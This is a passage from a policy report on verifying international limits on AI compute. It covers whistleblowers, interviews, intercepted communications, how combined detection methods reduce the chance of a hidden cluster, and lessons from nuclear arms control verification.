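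A human source also caused a major verification error. An Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and said he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence passed its reports to the United States but did not let American officers question him until 2004. Nearly 100 American intelligence reports relied on his story, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The laboratories did not exist. The CIA withdrew the reports in 2004, and Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

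### Why known cases mislead

A list of exposed programs leaves out those that are still secret, and it makes the typical delay before exposure look too short. If secret programs had a 5% chance of exposure each year, the average program would stay secret for 20 years. But 20 years after the programs began, a historian would know about only 64% of them, and those would have stayed secret for about nine years on average.

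Outsiders may suspect a program without learning what it has achieved. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk revealed the arsenal in 1993. Most lists of past cases omit false reports because agencies usually discard them quietly. Counting only the true tips therefore makes human sources look more accurate than they are.

### Giving whistleblowers a safe channel

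Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend whistleblower programs for finding hidden data centers. The hard part is giving employees a way to communicate while they are under surveillance. Encryption does not help if a camera can see the screen or the employer controls the computer.

Baker and colleagues propose that developers' staff visit a building that the verifier has secured. The agreement would require each developer to send relevant staff regularly, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. Every visit would last the same amount of time. An employee could read selected declarations on a computer supplied by the developer and then tell the verifier whether anything was wrong. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but unable to see the screen. To protect trade secrets,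 the two governments would agree beforehand which topics were allowed.

The visits would take little interviewer time. Four half-hour visits a year for each of 1,000 employees add up to 2,000 hours, slightly more than one interviewer's working year. But a violator would not send the staff of a hidden project, or might send impostors. Baker and colleagues propose checking visitors against public records and testing whether they know what their jobs require. A missing researcher could be a useful clue, especially if former colleagues are among the visitors.

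### Interviews and lie detection

The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they inspect. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could ask researchers what they were working on and compare their answers to find contradictions.

Iraq shows how fear can undermine private interviews with inspectors. A 2002 Security Council resolution gave UN inspectors the right to question Iraqis in private, or abroad with their families. On 7 March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that inspectors had requested private interviews with 38 people and only 10 had accepted on the UN's terms. Iraqi officials who said the banned weapons no longer existed were mostly telling the truth, but Western governments did not believe them. Interviews are of little use if the verifier would dismiss every denial as coached.

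Better lie detection could help inspectors find hidden violations. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs, which record signs of stress such as pulse and sweating, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Mulligan cites an AI system that used facial movements and gaze to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse elsewhere. Even at 98%, screening 1,000 employees of whom 10 were hiding a violation would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 20 honest people. Inspectors could use the results to decide whom to question again, but not to establish guilt.

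Researchers disagree about whether to develop lie detectors. Baker and colleagues do not recommend it, because governments could abuse them. AI Futures Project favors faster development in the list of further work that accompanies its *Plan A*, provided that it happens openly and no single government or company controls the result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would treat even a weak signal from a lie detector as a reason to investigate further. This is reasonable only if people are not punished for failing a test, and an authoritarian government would probably punish them.

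### Whistleblower law, rewards and asylum

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, June 2025) found that AI staff in the United States had no dedicated protection and had to rely on a patchwork of state laws. California has since passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data center electrician would therefore probably have to rely on the state's general protection for workers who report lawbreaking.

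The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security weaknesses, illegal conduct or dangers to the public. The Institute for Progress still listed it as pending in August 2026. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and from August 2026 the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act itself. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

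Whistleblower laws would help a government find violations by companies on its own territory, but they offer little protection to someone who exposes the government's own secret project. A Chinese engineer who told an American inspector about a military cluster could be prosecuted for espionage, and an American with a security clearance could go to prison for giving classified information to a foreign inspector. A treaty would have to make such disclosures legal, and both governments would have to keep that promise after an embarrassing leak.

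*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes whistleblower rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10–30% of the money it collects from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty would probably collect no fines from a cheating government, so the other members would have to fund the rewards. They could afford generous sums. At $30,000 per chip, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s is worth $300 million, and a reward of 10% of that would be $30 million.

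Large rewards would attract people who invent stories as well as real witnesses. Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation. That is sensible for money but much harder for asylum, because a genuine source may need to leave the country with their family before anyone can check the story. Fabricators may seek asylum too, as Curveball did. A government could offer temporary protection first and make permanent residence depend on the source's honesty rather than on whether inspectors found the site, since the violator might have moved the chips by then.

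### Intercepted communications

Signals intelligence covers the contents of calls and messages, records of who contacted whom, and information taken from computer networks. For AI, it might capture officials discussing a secret project, engineers ordering cooling equipment, or an administrator assigning thousands of chips to an unnamed user. Agencies could also search financial records for chip rentals and unusual hiring. Scher and Thiergart think hacking a rival's networks could help agencies estimate the abilities of models the rival uses only internally. They rate this as moderately feasible, with one to three years of preparation.

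Interception works best when an agency already knows whose communications to collect. A well-run covert project could keep its computers off the internet, encrypt its messages and ban phones from the building. Its suppliers, recruiters and contractors would be easier targets, and they also add to the number of people who know about the project.

An intercepted conversation can also be genuine and still mislead. Powell played the Security Council recordings of Iraqi officers talking about removing forbidden items before an inspection, and presented the recordings as evidence of concealment. Searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. The recordings are also consistent with officers clearing out leftovers to comply.

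Fake traffic would make intercepted communications harder to interpret. Mulligan imagines a country that uses AI to generate ten false phone calls for every call that matters. Eavesdroppers would have the contents of all eleven but not know which was real, while a human agent might know that a particular call took place without knowing what the speakers discussed. He concludes that agencies will need both intercepts and human sources.

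### Why inspectors depend on national agencies

International inspectorates do not run spies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and that states would not want to give an international body the power to spy on them. They suggest that smaller countries could rely on rivals to watch each other. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would have a strong interest in exposing the other's cheating.

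Governments that share intelligence with inspectors control what the inspectors learn and when. The United States did not brief the IAEA on the Syrian reactor until April 2008, seven months after the bombing, and by then Syria had cleared the site. When governments gave the IAEA documents about suspected Iranian weapons work, some refused to let it pass copies to Iran, which made it hard to demand a detailed answer. Intelligence agencies have good reasons for such limits, since a document can reveal who stole it. But the accused state can then call the evidence a forgery, and other member states cannot judge for themselves.

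Governments may also exaggerate. In 2007 a senior diplomat at the IAEA told the Los Angeles Times that almost all the intelligence the agency had received about Iran since 2002 had proved wrong. A government might also keep silent about a real violation to protect a source or save an agreement it values.

Close cooperation with intelligence agencies can ruin an inspectorate's reputation for neutrality. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection effort in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. This seemed to confirm what Iraq had long alleged, and the UN replaced the inspectorate later that year. An AI inspectorate could accept tips from any government, require enough detail to plan a visit, check the building itself, and send back only its finding on compliance.

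### US collection on Chinese AI

Little is public about what American agencies know of any secret AI work in China. In May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin that encouraged Chinese officials to make contact. ORCA, a research group in New Delhi, considers the results of the US strategy uncertain, arguing that Beijing has strengthened its defenses against spying while changes under the Trump administration may weaken American agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for the spy agencies, amid concern that a shortage was slowing their use of new models. The request shows that the agencies want to analyze more with AI, but not that they have better sources inside Chinese laboratories.

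The Institute for Progress proposed a larger effort in August 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, would join the CIA and the FBI in one organization devoted to Chinese technology, with shared offices, leaders and computer systems. Its targets would include Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, chipmakers, and the companies that run the laboratories' computers. Analysts could read all the raw agent reports and intercepted communications on these targets, and the agencies would hire outside AI specialists to help interpret them. The president would set up the organization through a classified memorandum.

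IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies learn where foreign rivals hold large quantities of compute and how they use it. It reasons that governments might want an agreement before better verification technology is ready, and would then depend heavily on spying. The plan would help because a CIA officer may miss the importance of a technical remark that an AI engineer would understand at once. Mulligan makes the same point and wants every CIA officer who recruits agents to get basic AI training.

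The proposal does not account for the risk of sharing raw reports. If hundreds of analysts can read them, one disloyal analyst can expose many agents, and the formula for leaks applies to the spies' own secrets too. The proposal would also have the same organization catch export violations, warn of dangerous AI and check China's promises, so China would have little reason to tolerate its intelligence collection as treaty monitoring. The usual treaty promise not to interfere with satellites and sensors has never required a state to tolerate foreign spies.

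### Whether AI makes spies more valuable

Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important. As AI makes technical collection cheap, every country will have good images and intercepts, so an advantage will come from information only people can provide, such as leaders' intentions or data on computers with no outside connection. He also expects agencies to need people to sort real information from AI-generated fakes. If AI undermines trust in electronic messages, older methods such as brief meetings and hidden packages would still work.

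But the argument is about the value of each additional source, not how many an agency can recruit. Mulligan accepts that the supply of sources may fall as AI systems replace people with access to secrets. AI can also search years of camera footage for two people whose paths crossed, which makes agents easier to catch. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that such surveillance had already made running spy networks much harder, more expensive and more labor-intensive. A verifier needs a reasonable chance of having someone inside a covert project, and that chance can fall even as each source becomes more valuable.

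Mulligan also warns that AI will help people fabricate intelligence. An official with a plausible job title but no real access could use a language model to produce consistent stories, documents and photographs for years. Curveball had to remember his own lies, and analysts might have caught him much sooner if they had questioned him directly.

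## How much the methods detect when combined

A careful government could defeat any one of the methods described so far. Defeating all of them at once is harder, and most treaty proposals rely on this. How much harder depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons or the same one.

### Three channels that find nothing

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival state has a covert project. It watches through satellite images, trade records and human sources. If a project exists, the images and the trade records would each miss it half the time, and the human sources would miss it 40% of the time. (These rates are made up, because nobody has measured the real ones.) After a year, none of the three has found anything.

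If the channels fail independently, the chance that all three miss a real project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. The government could have heard nothing for two reasons:

a project exists and all three channels missed it: 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01

no project exists: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

Together, the three mediocre channels cut the estimated chance that a project exists to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%, roughly a ninth of its earlier value.

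The result is much weaker if the channels miss the same violators. If any violator who can keep the secret from human sources can also keep it off the images and out of the trade records, the chance that all three miss is 0.4, the same as for the human sources alone, and the estimate falls only to 4.3% (0.04 ÷ 0.94).

Real channels probably fall somewhere in between. If one violator in ten knows all three methods and has beaten them, and the channels fail independently against the other nine, the chance of a complete miss is 0.19 and the estimate falls to 2.1%. A fourth channel that caught all the other violators would lower it only to 1.1%, because the well-prepared violator would still escape. A method that the violator doesn't know about would help more than several familiar ones.

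The starting estimate matters too. A government that began at 50% would end at 9% if the channels were independent and at 29% if they failed together. Two governments could therefore draw different conclusions from the same lack of detections without either making an arithmetic error. Waiting another year helps less than it might seem, because a site hidden well enough to escape detection once will probably escape again.

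### What false alarms cost

The example so far has assumed that the channels never raise an alarm over nothing. If each of them does so in 10% of the years when no project exists, and the false alarms are independent, the results look like this:

| What the channels report | Chance that a project exists, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| All three silent | 1.5% |
| Alarm from images only | 12% |
| Alarm from human sources only | 17% |
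| Alarms from images and trade records, human sources silent | 55% |
| Alarms from all three | 94% |

An alarm from the images alone barely changes the estimate, because the lack of alarms from the other two channels offsets it. Yet an honest country would set off at least one alarm in 27% of years, so a verifier watching ten honest countries would have to deal with an average of nearly three such cases a year.

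The verifier can choose how much evidence it wants before it acts. If it acts on any alarm, it responds to 90% of real projects and 27% of honest years. If it waits for two alarms, it responds to 55% of real projects and 3% of honest years. A sensible verifier would treat a single alarm as a reason to look harder, with better images or a request for a visit. A refused visit would also be informative. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could define the refusal as a breach.

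Alarms can share a cause, just as failures can. An analyst who counted the nearly 100 reports based on Curveball's story as separate confirmations would have become almost certain of something false. A milder version of the problem affects Epoch AI's two estimates of chip smuggling, one based on diversion and the other on resale. Some sources describe both the diversion and the resale of the same chips, so an error in such a source would push both estimates in the same direction.

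### How independent the six layers are

Each of the six layers of verification in Baker and colleagues' survey depends on something different:

| Layer | What it depends on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The companies that design and make the chips | A weakness that a supplier planted or overlooked |
| Network taps that copy the data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have examined | Tampering with the devices |
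| Power meters and similar sensors, plus reruns of declared work | Accurate estimates of the power a job should need | Code or data designed to fool the rerun |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who know about a violation and object to it | A small, loyal or frightened staff |
| Interviews | Employees who cannot lie convincingly | Coaching |
| National intelligence | Access to the rival's people and networks | The rival's security service |

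The layers are independent of one another at a declared data center. A chipmaker that planted a weakness in its chips could fool the features inside them, but this would not alter a power meter on the wall or stop an engineer from reporting the fraud. Baker and colleagues also propose a way to use each layer to check for hidden data centers.

The layers are less independent when a site is hidden. Taps and meters monitor only the chips they are attached to, and a covert project would not attach them. The three technical layers can reveal such a site only indirectly, when a chip that should be reporting is missing. They all need a complete list of chips for this, so an error in the list would make them fail together. The three human layers also share a weakness, because a government that selects a small, loyal team makes it harder to find a whistleblower, a nervous interviewee or a spy. Intercepted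 communications are a partial exception, since they don't require anyone to be disloyal.

The share of projects that escape detection depends heavily on whether the layers miss projects independently. If six layers each miss half of all projects independently, only 1.6% escape all six. If the layers instead form two independent groups of three, and the layers within each group always miss the same projects, 25% escape.

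Any agreement signed soon would have only the human layers. Baker and colleagues studied only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so they do not claim that the six layers would detect anything smaller.

Satellite images and customs records are weak by themselves, but they don't depend on disloyal staff or trustworthy chips, so they should add more to a combination than their individual detection rates suggest. Like the methods that rely on people, though, they are less likely to detect smaller projects.

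### How large a site could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, with all the methods combined, detection gets much worse below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that a verifier could not fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They expect independent methods to work better together than alone.

They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as an agreement's limits get lower. Registered chips are no harder to monitor under a low limit, because inspectors already know where they are. Chips leaving the factory can be followed under any limit, although small thefts in transit matter more when the limit is low. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if the verifier can't find hidden sites, the agreement covers only the compute that governments choose to show. Two of the eight proposals they compared include no measure for finding hidden sites. One would ban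 training runs above 10^25 FLOP and the other above 10^27.

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on the small test of Clymer's classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show that detection is possible at some size, but not the size below which it becomes impossible. The range for hidden sites has less evidence behind it because the classifier was never tried on a disguised building, and they describe concealment as under-investigated and highly uncertain. A skilled violator might therefore hide a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a skilled agency might find one with fewer than 10,000.

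DeepSeek has said it needs 200,000 Huawei 950 chips, equal to roughly 100,000 H100s, which gives some idea of how much compute matters. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be difficult to conceal, which is mildly reassuring for now. By another measure the relevant amount is larger, since Transformer reported that OpenAI planned to run its automated AI researcher on about eight times the effective compute that DeepSeek has in total.

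### Plan A's estimate of a covert project

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario presenting Plan A, the United States and China agree on a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the deal without forecasting that it will happen, but it does predict the effects the scenario describes. A supplement estimates how much compute China could hide.

The estimate assumes that both sides are competent, with China starting to divert chips a year before the deal and the United States carrying out the plan's countermeasures well. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so this range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median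 estimate was 1.5 million, but the covert project in the scenario has about 500,000.

These figures describe what China could collect before anyone searches for it. Plan A's designers think a search would very probably find a project of 500,000, though they hold this view less firmly than others. They don't expect to be very confident that no covert project exists until 2040, eleven years into the deal, and that confidence depends on lie detectors and on private ways of checking AI workloads that are still in development.

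Larsen, one of the scenario's six authors, wrote for AI Futures Project that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. He also listed two ways a covert project could save work. It might steal the finished files of a leading model, or it might train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The group is unsure how to limit either method, and counting chips would not reveal either one.

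Plan A's main defense is that a project with so few chips would fall behind. Its designers compare the covert project with what they call an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. AI Futures Project estimates that this process would be about six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, which is 200 times as many as the covert project has. Applying the sixfold slowdown to each factor of ten makes the process about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120.

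That calculation applies the estimate well beyond the single step it describes. It also exaggerates the gap between the covert project and any one competitor, because it treats all the world's research chips as one project, although many companies would share them. A covert project would do better if it kept copying published research, and Plan A would require companies to publish their AI research.

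Compared with the world's compute, even the largest of these projects is small. Compared with the limits in treaty proposals, none of them is. At 40% utilization:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the stock at the end of 2026 (43 million) | Share of Plan A's 2029 stock (200 million) | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run | Time for a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.005% | 290 days | 8 years |
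| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.2% | 0.25% | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1,500,000 | 3.5% | 0.75% | 2 days | 19 days |

The project in Plan A's scenario could use its 500,000 H100-equivalents to exceed the highest proposed limit in two months, even if it never caught up with the declared projects.

The declared sites may offer a violator more compute than the hidden ones. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes to making models more capable. They argue that audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that error applied to the whole stock of 43 million H100-equivalents, it would amount to 2.6 million, about four times the upper end of Plan A's range for hidden compute (1.4%, or about 600,000). The audits need detailed logs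 of what the chips are doing, which cameras and site visits cannot supply, so a verifier with only conventional methods would face a larger error.

### Three inspections or seven

By the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven, the United States had already reduced its demand from about 20. The remaining difference was larger than it appears from the numbers.

Suppose seismographs record 50 events in a year that could be earthquakes or explosions. Five are secret tests, and inspectors choose their visits at random. With three visits they have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site, and with seven they have a 55% chance. At a 28% risk, cheating breaks even for a government if the loss from being caught is 2.6 times the gain from success. At 55%, it breaks even if the loss is only 0.8 times the gain.

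Neither figure is enough to determine what detection rate a government should accept, because that also depends on how much a violation is worth to the violator. For a few underground explosions in 1963, a 28% risk of exposure might have been enough to deter a cautious leader. An AI project that could bring a permanent lead would be harder to deter. If a government considering such a project expected to gain a hundred times what it could lose, deterring it would take a detection rate of about 99%.

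Arms controllers have long been willing to tolerate some undetected cheating, as long as the cheater would gain little from it. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by the nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon (2026), describes the IAEA's main task in similar terms, as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. They advise AI researchers to avoid worst-case thinking, but acknowledge that this gets harder as the stakes rise, because uncertainty about a rival's abilities can push a government into damaging reactions.

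Verification seems worthwhile even if it is imperfect. A treaty that had to rule out every hidden server would never be signed, and without an imperfect treaty, governments would often have no information at all. How much certainty they need also depends on the type of agreement. War on the Rocks considers one in which each side promises to declare large training runs in advance. This would only reduce surprise, not cap anyone's abilities, so a missed violation would harm the other side less and the two governments could accept less certainty.

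But the argument works only if somebody can say what a significant quantity of compute is. The IAEA sets the figure for highly enriched uranium at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. Politicians have not even settled the simpler question of how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington this question. None of them had a clear answer, and Qian concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". A government that cannot answer that question will probably also struggle to decide how much hidden compute would be too much.

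Test-ban verification eventually improved. A global network of sensors, set up under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, even though its yield was below one kiloton. The treaty still has not entered into force, which fits Panda's view that the main obstacles to verification have been political.

### Finding a project in time

The IAEA also aims to discover the diversion of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, since a state could turn either into a weapon in weeks. A comparable target for AI would depend on the length of a training run, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in only 29 days.

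Conventional methods almost never work that fast. Insiders took between two and fifteen years to expose the secret weapons programs described earlier, and satellite images typically date a building's opening only to within a few months. The verifier's best chance is to find the project before training starts. If the combined methods have a 50% chance of finding a site in any year, spread evenly over the year, a project that spends two years on construction and one month on training has a 76% chance of being found, and the month of training contributes only about one percentage point of that.

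A violator who moved diverted chips into an existing building could avoid the two years of construction, leaving about a 5% chance of exposure during the run. A smaller cluster would not obviously help. A run on 10,000 H100s would take 290 days and face a 42% chance of exposure at the same yearly rate, though the rate for a smaller site should be lower. The better choice for a violator depends on how steeply the detection rate falls as sites get smaller, and the classifier's four missed sites are too few to settle that.

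A verifier also needs time to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not say what response would deter a violator. A government that learned of a covert project would have to convince its allies, confront the rival and perhaps demand access while the training continued. A 29-day run might finish before an inspection could be arranged, even if the site were found on the first day.

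A government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticized Plan A, calls such chips "dry tinder" because the plan would restrict research while letting the world's compute keep growing, and a government could quickly redirect that compute if the deal collapsed. Verification would provide immediate warning, but little time to act.

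### Better algorithms

All of these comparisons treat the compute that a dangerous model needs as fixed, and it has been falling. If it fell to a third every year, a pace in line with past progress in language models, a 100,000-chip project would shrink quickly:

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33,000 |
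| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

Within about two years the project would shrink to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder, and by the third year it would be well below that size. Faster chips would also shrink the building. An agreement that kept its limit at 10^26 FLOP would permit the dangerous model by the end of the first year, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit toward sizes that no one can verify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the pace at which such projects shrink to determine how long current methods remain useful.

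An agreement could slow the decline by restricting research as well as training. Plan A aims to hold back algorithmic progress while letting the number of chips grow. It argues that growth through chips leaves a covert project further behind, because the project can copy a better algorithm but not a chip.

In the comments under AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one commenter expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted limits on spreading such knowledge. Another thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on compute, which would make the danger much smaller. A third objected that secrecy would not solve the verification problem, since the American and Chinese governments would both know the algorithm and each could run it without the other knowing.

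The opposite policy is to restrict chips and let research continue more slowly. Larsen accepts that this would be easier to enforce than Plan A, and it would also leave fewer chips available for a sudden acceleration in AI development. But declared projects would have less compute, so a hidden project of a given size would be a larger share of the total. A sudden breakthrough could still make a small cluster dangerous. A common rough estimate puts the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second, the speed of one H100 chip, which suggests that AI could become much more efficient. Nobody knows whether developers can get close to the brain's efficiency.

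### Training on scattered chips

A violator could also split a training run among many small sites. War on the Rocks treats this as a different problem from finding one secret cluster, because each part of the run might look lawful and the verifier would have to add up work done by different companies in different countries.

The gap is widest for the lowest limits. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that the institute's own draft treaty had not dealt adequately with distributed training. The treaty requires registration above 16 H100-equivalents. A violator would need 1,000 H100s to reach its training limit in 29 days, and in groups of 16 these would fit in 63 sites, each with two servers and using about as much power as a few large ovens. If slow connections between the sites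 halved the speed, the violator would need 125 sites for the same schedule.

Scattering the chips creates new risks for the violator. If each place had a 1% chance of discovery during the run, the chance of at least one being found would be 47% with 63 places and 72% with 125. Inspectors who found one could examine its connections to locate the others. Finding one place would not by itself stop the run, because the remaining places would hold nearly all the chips.

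Network traffic reveals little about a single site, but it is more useful to the verifier in this case because scattered sites have to exchange updates over outside lines throughout the run. Sixty ordinary offices that constantly sent each other large encrypted files would look strange to an internet carrier. Developers are working on methods that need far less of this traffic, mostly to train across several data centers, which is lawful. Koopmanschap and Barten count such low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make limits harder to enforce.

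## What has to be prepared before a crisis

Some of the evidence a verifier needs is available only for a short time. A chip leaves the factory only once, and a building site is recognizable as one for about two years. Governments might suddenly agree to limit AI after an accident or a scare, and a verifier would then have to rely on whatever evidence someone had already collected.

### Why the evidence cannot wait

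Iran's uranium shows the problems a gap in monitoring can cause. As of June 2026, it was unclear where the country's roughly 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. They might have been under rubble from American and Israeli air strikes, or Iran might have moved them. A US-Iranian memorandum calls for diluting the uranium under IAEA supervision. In RFE/RL's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, Matthew Sharp, a former White House official for Iran, says the order of work matters. If inspectors measure the uranium before Iran dilutes it, they can calculate how much diluted uranium to expect. If Iran dilutes it first, they will struggle to learn how much there was originally.

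Chips made without records create the same difficulty. Suppose a registry recorded every new chip, and investigators could trace 95% of the older ones. If the registry began at the end of 2026, with a world stock of 43 million H100-equivalents, about 2.2 million would remain untraced. Each month of delay would add about 96,000 more from Nvidia's output alone, nearly enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month.

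US export rules require companies to keep their records for only five years, so in late 2027 sellers may begin discarding those from the first months of the October 2022 chip controls. Free satellite images will remain available, but sharp images of a particular site in a particular month exist only if someone ordered them.

Recruiting spies takes the longest. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer who became one of the CIA's most valuable agents, approached an American in Moscow in January 1977. Although he had volunteered, the agency feared a trap and did not meet him in person until January 1979. An agency that began looking for sources in Chinese AI laboratories on the day of an agreement could expect little from them in the agreement's first year.

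### What three nuclear programs made possible

In 1958 American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 land stations to police a ban on nuclear tests. They had good data from only one underground explosion. American tests that autumn indicated that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and the American and Soviet governments argued about the consequences for years.

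ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began **Project Vela** in 1959, four years before there was a treaty to verify. One part of the project developed satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space, and the first pair went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. Another part paid for about 120 standardized seismograph stations around the world, whose records helped scientists distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Vela gave the United States early confidence in the 1963 treaty, and its seismic research began decades before the underground test ban it was meant to support, which did not come until 1996.

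**The Group of Scientific Experts** worked for even longer without a treaty. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, and seismologists from both sides of the Cold War designed a system for sharing earthquake data. They tested it in three large international trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When negotiations on a full test ban opened in 1994, diplomats could adopt much of a design that scientists from many countries already understood. The treaty's global sensor network grew out of this work.

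**The Joint Verification Experiment** resolved a narrower dispute over how to measure the size of an underground nuclear explosion. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it went unratified because the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how to measure them. In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries joined the talks in Geneva and proposed to settle the question by experiment (Steiger 2019, *Joint Verification Experiment*). The governments signed an agreement in May 1988. On 17 August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans placed a cable in a hole beside the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

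The treaty was then ratified in 1990. Steiger credits the experiment with making this possible, and participants on both sides trace later cooperation between the weapons laboratories to it. Mikhail Gorbachev's thaw probably deserves some of the credit, since it permitted the experiment. Even so, the case is the best evidence that a joint trial can end a technical argument that diplomats have failed to settle for more than a decade.

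Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) drew a similar lesson from the wider nuclear record. He judged that preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to levels that nuclear negotiators had managed. He advised building an incomplete verification system early, with enough legal authority and precedent that governments could quickly close its gaps once they wanted to.

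### Seven preparations

No government has published a plan or budget for verifying an AI agreement with conventional methods, so the lead times below come mostly from comparable arms control work, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Preparation | Who would do it | Lead time | Cost | Begun by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of chips and sites | Export agencies, chip sellers, intelligence agencies | Months for large owners, about two years for small ones | No estimate | Only as public estimates by researchers |
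| Archive of images | Intelligence agencies or a research group | None, but it must run continuously | About $2 million to $45 million a year for 500 sites | Partly, for known sites |
| Inspectors and equipment | Each government, or a new international body | Six months to three years | Tens of millions of dollars for a test cluster | Barely |
| Legal authority | Legislatures | One to three years | Small | Not for foreign inspectors |
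| Agreed definitions | Diplomats and technical experts | One to two years | Small | In unofficial talks |
| Channel for disputed findings | Both governments | Months | Small | No, although they have agreed on a channel for accidents |
| Rehearsals | Inspectors and data center operators | Three months to four years | About $10 million for a large exercise | No |

An inventory of chips would start with the sellers' sales records. The IFP report recommends that BIS track who buys American chips and compile the records into a registry. China would have to do the same for Huawei's sales, and each government would need a reason to believe the other's figures. An international inventory could be quick once both sides wanted it. Under the INF missile treaty, American inspectors visited about 130 Soviet sites in 60 days in 1988 to confirm the numbers Moscow had declared.

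Images are cheap by comparison. Photographing 25 square kilometers around each of 500 sites once a month would cost about $2.3 million a year at $15 per square kilometer, the lowest commercial price, and $45 million at $300. Intelligence agencies presumably hold far more images, but secrecy rules, which would not apply to a commercial archive, may prevent them from showing these to an international inspectorate.

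The missile treaty also shows how fast a government can train inspectors. The United States created an inspection agency in January 1988, held practice inspections in the spring, and sent its first teams in July. It could recruit soldiers who already knew missiles, but AI verification has no such pool. By IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on its technical side. Inspectors also need to borrow chips to practice testing them, because one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million.

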